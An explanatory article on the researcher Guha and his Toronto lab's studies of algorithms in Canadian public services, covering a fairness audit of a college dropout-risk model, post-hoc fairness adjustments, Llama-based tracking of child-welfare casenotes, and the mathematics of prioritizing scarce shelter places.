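Guha has publicly criticized how governments use algorithms, but he told the University of Toronto he was "not against algorithm implementation". He wanted agencies to replace risk assessments with assessments of a family's strengths, and doubted that algorithms save governments money. On Radical AI he argued that algorithms often add another layer of bureaucracy. He blamed the senior officials and politicians who pay for the systems more than the caseworkers who have to use them. He also praised Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, one of the best-known users of a child welfare risk model, for improving outcomes in several ways, though he accepted that its algorithm had sometimes gone wrong.

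According to his University of Toronto profile, Guha has worked on AI projects with municipal, provincial and federal bodies in Canada and has advised state agencies in the United States. He publishes *The Public Interest Technologist*, a newsletter on AI and audits for practitioners. He also helped design an online course on the ethics of AI for UNESCO and LG AI Research, and was lead author of its module on fairness, non-discrimination and inclusion. At the launch, he said that high-impact AI needs clear evidence of safety, fairness and accountability, and that the people who build and run it need better practical skills.

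The profile also summarises Guha's recent comments in the Canadian media. He told CTV News that AI regulation was focused on the wrong place and that there should be guardrails around "reasonable areas", though the summary does not specify those areas. In another CTV item, he and the doctoral candidate Kaushar Mahetaji called for better tools to detect AI-generated images.

On CBC, Guha discussed Canadian data in foreign hands and said that the country's businesses and public sector were "heavily dependent on the American big tech companies". This matters partly because of the US CLOUD Act, which lets American police and prosecutors use legal process to make US technology companies hand over data, even data stored abroad (Policy Options, 2026). Canadian records stored in Canada can therefore still be subject to American law if a US company runs the server.

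Half of the ten media entries on the profile concern data centres, including Ontario's policy on them, a plan for two in Toronto and a dispute in Hamilton. The developer Slate Asset Management wanted to build an AI data centre on Hamilton's industrial waterfront. The plan set off a large protest, and the city later refused Slate's application to divide the land, according to CHCH's *AI data centres*. The profile lists the subjects of Guha's data centre interviews but not his position on any of the projects.

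Just before Canada released its AI strategy in June 2026, Guha said in Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy to be released as survey suggests public trust gap* that he was "very cautiously optimistic" that it would strike the right balance between encouraging AI and earning public trust. The same article reported an Ipsos survey of 32 countries in which Canadians were the most likely to say that AI made them nervous, at 67%. Guha said that Canada lacked the governance frameworks it needed. He thought that passing concrete regulations would do more for trust than a government asking people to trust it, and that a strategy that only gave agencies money and tasks would not be enough.

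Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy, AI for All, on 4 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It promised new laws on privacy and online harms, but Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* found no date for introducing either bill and no concrete commitment to regulate the AI industry beyond them. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, noted in 2026 that Canada still had no binding legal rules on the development and operation of AI. An earlier attempt, Bill C-27, had died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and ended the parliamentary session. When the strategy was released, it did not yet provide the regulations that Guha thought would build trust.

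## Studies by the Toronto lab of colleges, child welfare and rationing

### An early warning system at Centennial College

In a 2023 review of research on algorithms in higher education, Kelly McConvey, Guha and Anastasia Kuzminykh called for more studies of how colleges use them in practice. McConvey then did fieldwork at Centennial College, one of Ontario's 24 publicly assisted colleges, while working there full-time. From May to August 2023, McConvey interviewed 33 people at the college, from students to vice-presidents. McConvey and Guha found that the college used algorithms to forecast enrolment, and so revenue, and to identify students at risk of dropping out. Interviewees mostly described using data as a way to manage scarce resources. Over a decade, public funding had fallen from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' income. The province had also frozen domestic tuition, and colleges had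 turned to international students, whose numbers grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019.

McConvey and Guha described a cycle in which financial pressure leads a college to adopt algorithms, the algorithms require more data about students, and the data gives administrators more power to pursue further savings. They called it the ASP-HEI Cycle, for algorithms, student data and power in higher education institutions. They also argued that the algorithms would worsen existing inequalities, a claim that interviews alone could not test.

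McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, tested that argument on the college's early warning system. They audited a replica built from the college's training data and design documents, not the working model itself. The data covered 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, 61,375 for domestic students and 40,978 for international students. The replica used 45 facts available when a student started, such as programme, age, gender, and school grades or English test scores.

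Like the college, the researchers trained separate models for domestic and international students. They used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The models estimated the probability that a student would finish the programme in the time allowed. Withdrawal, failure and transfer all counted as not finishing. The system then labelled the top 50% of students Low Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the bottom 23% High Risk.

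The researchers tested the replica on 15,461 students. Its errors fell differently on different groups.

| Group | Domestic non-finishers missed | Domestic finishers wrongly flagged | International non-finishers missed | International finishers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| Men | 23% | 17% | 18% | 8% |
| Aged 19–20 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Aged 26–30 | 33% | 9% | 25% | 3% |
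| Aged 36–40 | 61% | 8% | 70% | 2% |

Among students who were going to finish, men and younger students were more likely to get an unnecessary warning, while among those who were going to leave, women and older students were more likely to get no warning. Age made the largest difference, and the model missed most of the students aged 36 to 40 who did not finish.

Some of the difference between men and women reflects how often they finish. In the training data, 41% of domestic men and 27% of domestic women did not finish. Given those figures and the error rates above, the model would flag about 42% of the men and 26% of the women, which is close to the true shares. However, it was still less likely to flag a woman who was going to leave than a man who was going to leave.

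The result for international students is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract lists them among the groups that the system flagged disproportionately, but among students who finished, the model wrongly flagged international students about half as often as domestic ones. The figure supporting the abstract's claim covers only students who did not finish. In that group, international students were 1.12 times as likely as domestic ones to be in the High Risk tier. Those warnings were correct and might have brought the students help.

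McConvey and colleagues presented the audit at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. They argued that the tiers amplified the model's disparities, but the evidence for this is modest. Among students who did not finish, 74% of men and 63% of women were in the High Risk tier, a gap of 11 points. The table above implies that the gap was 9 points for domestic students and 8 for international students before students were sorted into tiers. The paper also contrasts the 1.12 ratio for residency with a ratio of 1.08 in the models' accuracy, but its reported accuracies of 91% and 82% give a ratio of 1.11.

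A better objection to the tiers is that they discard information. Medium Risk covers probabilities from about 0.4 to about 0.8, so a student who will probably drop out gets the same response as one who will probably finish. Advisers may also take the label to mean a moderate need for help, when it often means that the prediction is uncertain.

The choice of outcome also makes the score a poor guide to who needs support, because a student who transfers elsewhere counts as unsuccessful, while one who struggles badly but finishes counts as a success. The researchers had no data on race, disability or the help students received. They could show who would get a warning but not whether the warnings helped.

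### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A college that buys a model often can't see how it works or retrain it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, asked whether such a college could make the results fairer by changing only the model's predictions. They went back to the college where McConvey had done the fieldwork, built a new replica from 168,550 first-semester records, and treated it as a model they couldn't inspect or retrain. They tested six published methods for adjusting its predictions on 42,138 students.

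Before those adjustments, the new replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones, so it flagged domestic students far more often. It also missed 56% of international non-finishers and 44% of domestic ones, whereas the audit's replica had missed fewer international students. The two replicas used data from different years and split and adjusted it differently. Their findings on residency are therefore less certain than those on age and gender, where both replicas missed more women and older students.

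None of the six methods solved the problem. Three of the results show how a fairness measure can improve, or a method can appear to help a disadvantaged group, while students are worse served:

- One method aimed its corrections at the smaller group, on the assumption that it was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already had the more favourable predictions. The share of their non-finishers that the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.
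- Another made the model almost equally good at recognising men and women who would finish, but did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of non-finishers missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.
- A third gave every group a predicted success rate of about 50%. This would flag half of all students, or about 100 for each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students.

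McConvey and colleagues used the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the figures on a dashboard while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. Some of the failures came from the researchers' own implementation, in which two methods used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. When the researchers instead chose the group with the lower predicted success rate, one of the methods cut the residency gap in predictions from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it also missed 50% of domestic non-finishers, up from 44%.

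When groups of students finish college at different rates, it is mathematically impossible to give them equal prediction rates and equal error rates while also keeping the probabilities accurate for each group, however well a model is implemented. A college therefore has to decide which errors matter most. The researchers recommended contracts that require vendors to disclose how they developed a model, share regular audits and allow retraining, so that colleges could do more than adjust its output.

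### Tracking families' progress with language models

A large Canadian child welfare agency was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for too long, which put them under stress and took caseworkers' time from other families. The lab's study *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models could track families' progress using their casenotes. Two of the authors worked at the agency.

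The data covered 720 families whose cases ended by June 2025 after an average of 275 days. Caseworkers had written 52,748 ordinary casenotes about them. The data also included service plans for 654 of the families. These plans set broad objectives and the activities meant to achieve them. For example, an objective might be for a child to grow up with parents who resolve conflicts in a healthy way, and the activity might be for a parent to learn to control their anger.

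The researchers first compared the subjects of the plans and the notes using BERTopic, a topic model that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups texts with similar numbers. It can match texts that express similar ideas in different words, which the word-count model in the Facebook study could not do directly. BERTopic found 60 topics in the notes, 38 in the objectives and 82 in the activities. The researchers and agency staff combined these into 12 themes, nine of which appeared in all three kinds of text. The team used the activities to track progress because they were more specific than the objectives.

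For that task they used Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They chose a small version with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, because it could run on local computers without sending confidential notes to an outside company. They selected 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. They told the model to summarise each casenote and then answer yes or no to whether it showed work or progress on a given activity.

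Erina Moon read all 6,031 notes in these cases and labelled them by hand, consulting the two agency authors about unclear ones. The table compares the model's answers with these labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

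| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did best on short, simple cases. Its main error was identifying progress where there was none, especially in longer cases, which the agency most wanted help with. It did slightly better on the longest group of cases than on the second longest.

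The most useful finding was that the longest cases drifted from their plans. In all other cases, about half of the notes concerned planned activities throughout. In the longest, that share fell in the later stages as new problems arose, such as a parent's arrest or drug use, and it recovered only briefly when caseworkers wrote a new plan. Llama also sorted the notes by theme, which showed that health, legal and conflict issues outside the plan were becoming more common. The agency authors suggested that a tool could detect such a change and prompt a caseworker to review the plan.

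That tool does not exist yet. The finding depended on Moon labeling work as planned or unplanned by hand, and the researchers only spot-checked the themes Llama produced. An agency would need the model to label the work and identify themes reliably.

Many of Llama's errors had simple causes. If a plan mentioned a "safety plan", the model tended to count any note about safety. It failed to count a mother's hospital stay as evidence about mental health treatment because the note used an abbreviation and the name of a form. The researchers had also removed people's names, so when a plan required one parent to do something, the model often counted it as done if anyone had done it.

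Other cases were difficult for people too. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. The agency authors said that managers might not count this as progress on the plan, though it could also be a legitimate way to build trust with the family. In another case, a parent kept cancelling visits with a child. The first cancellations seemed harmless, but they later formed a pattern that showed the parent was not meeting the plan.

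Newer models would probably do better than Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024. They are likely to recognize more abbreviations and specialist terms, and one that could read a whole case file might detect the pattern of cancelled visits sooner. An agency running a model on its own computers could also leave the names in. But a better model would not settle whether a caseworker's mediation should count, make an outdated plan a good measure of progress, or recover what a caseworker left out of the notes.

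The study also can't show how close Llama came to human performance. Only Moon labeled all the notes, so we don't know how often two trained people would have agreed. If they often disagreed, some of the model's apparent errors would be differences of judgment. Moon and colleagues recommended using language models to help caseworkers find information and leaving decisions about progress to people.

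### Ranking people for scarce places

Moon and Guha's 2024 review of homelessness algorithms found that the systems often failed to account for scarce resources. Even an accurate prediction does not increase the supply of foster homes or apartments. Guha also co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a 35-author paper led by Lydia Liu. It argued that people should judge a predictive system as a policy, considering where an agency uses it and what the agency can do in response, as well as the model's accuracy.

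In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) applied this approach to the rules for distributing places and compared two of them mathematically. Suppose an agency has *B* places and divides people into categories, with *nᵢ* people in category *i*.

Under hierarchical prioritization, the agency serves the highest category first, then the next, until the places run out. Everyone in the category where they run out has an equal chance. If *Aᵢ* is the number of people in all higher categories, the chance of a place for someone in category *i* is

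*Pᵢ* = min(1, max(0, (*B* − *Aᵢ*) / *nᵢ*)).

Under weighted prioritization, each category gets a fixed share of the places, set by its weight *wᵢ*. The chance for someone in category *i* is

*Pᵢ* = min(1, *wᵢB* / (*nᵢ* Σ*wⱼ*)).

The simplest version of the weighted rule leaves places unused if a category gets more than it needs.

An invented example shows how the rules affect groups spread unevenly across the categories. Three ranked categories hold 10, 30 and 60 people. Group X has 8, 12 and 20 of them, and group Y has 2, 18 and 40. With 25 places and strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the first category and half of the second. That gives places to 14 of the 40 people in X (35%) and 11 of the 60 in Y (18.3%). With 10 places, it serves 8 people in X (20%) and 2 in Y (3.3%). The table also shows the weighted rule, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

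| | Ranked, 25 places | Ranked, 10 places | Weighted, 25 places | Weighted, 10 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X served | 35.0% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| Group Y served | 18.3% | 3.3% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| Gap in points | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Ratio of X to Y | 1.9 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top category served | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Under strict ranking, the cut leaves the gap unchanged but more than triples the ratio. An official looking only at the gap would miss that group Y's chance of a place falls from about half of group X's to a sixth of it.

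The paper's main result explains why this can happen. Let *G* be the share of a group that gets a place and *G′* the amount by which one more place raises that share. The ratio's sensitivity to the budget, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

|*G′*ₓ / *G*ₓ − *G′*ᵧ / *G*ᵧ|.

The paper adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Even a small change in the budget can change the ratio sharply if the places run out partway through a category and both groups have some chance of a place, but one group's chance is close to zero. Under the weighted rule, the ratio stays almost constant until some category has all the places it needs.

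A smaller budget does not always increase the ratio. In the example, cutting the budget again from 10 places to 5 would leave the ratio at 6, because the agency would be serving only the top category and both groups' chances would fall by half. The paper's appendix gives the formula for this case, which depends only on how each group is represented in the top category. The ratio can grow without limit as the budget falls only if one group has nobody in that category.

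Moon and Guha's example uses October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city, which their references indicate is Toronto. They compared refugee claimants with other shelter users under a rule that housed families before single adults. With enough housing for 5% of people, 5.5% of claimants and 4.4% of other users would get a place. The gap is about one percentage point, but it makes claimants' chances 26% higher. Weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%. The difference is real but much smaller than the formula allows.

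Moon and Guha argued that people seeking help may experience the ratio more directly than the gap, because they compare their chances with other people's. This is plausible, but Moon and Guha did not ask anyone in a shelter. Someone with a 4.4% chance might care more about the shortage of housing than about another group's 5.5%.

Ranking by need may still be the fairest way to allocate scarce places. In the invented example, the ratio is 6 because 20% of group X and only 3.3% of group Y are in the category with the greatest need. The weighted rule narrows the gap between the groups, but with 10 places, six of the ten people in that category lose their places to people with less need. That would be hard to defend if a place could prevent a death or serious injury. Moon and Guha accepted that a lottery or first-come, first-served rule may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's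 needs are much more acute, and wrote that they did not want to delegitimize prioritization.

That defence of ranking works only if the categories measure need well. Putting every family ahead of every single adult fails that test, because a single adult may be in greater danger than a particular family. Errors at the top of the ranking matter more as the budget shrinks, because people ranked too low lose any chance of a place. An agency with few places therefore has good reason to check whether its top category misses people in some groups, as the Centennial model missed older students. If the ranking is sound, a high ratio is a poor reason to abandon it, but the ratio does show how much a budget cut harms the people just below the cutoff.
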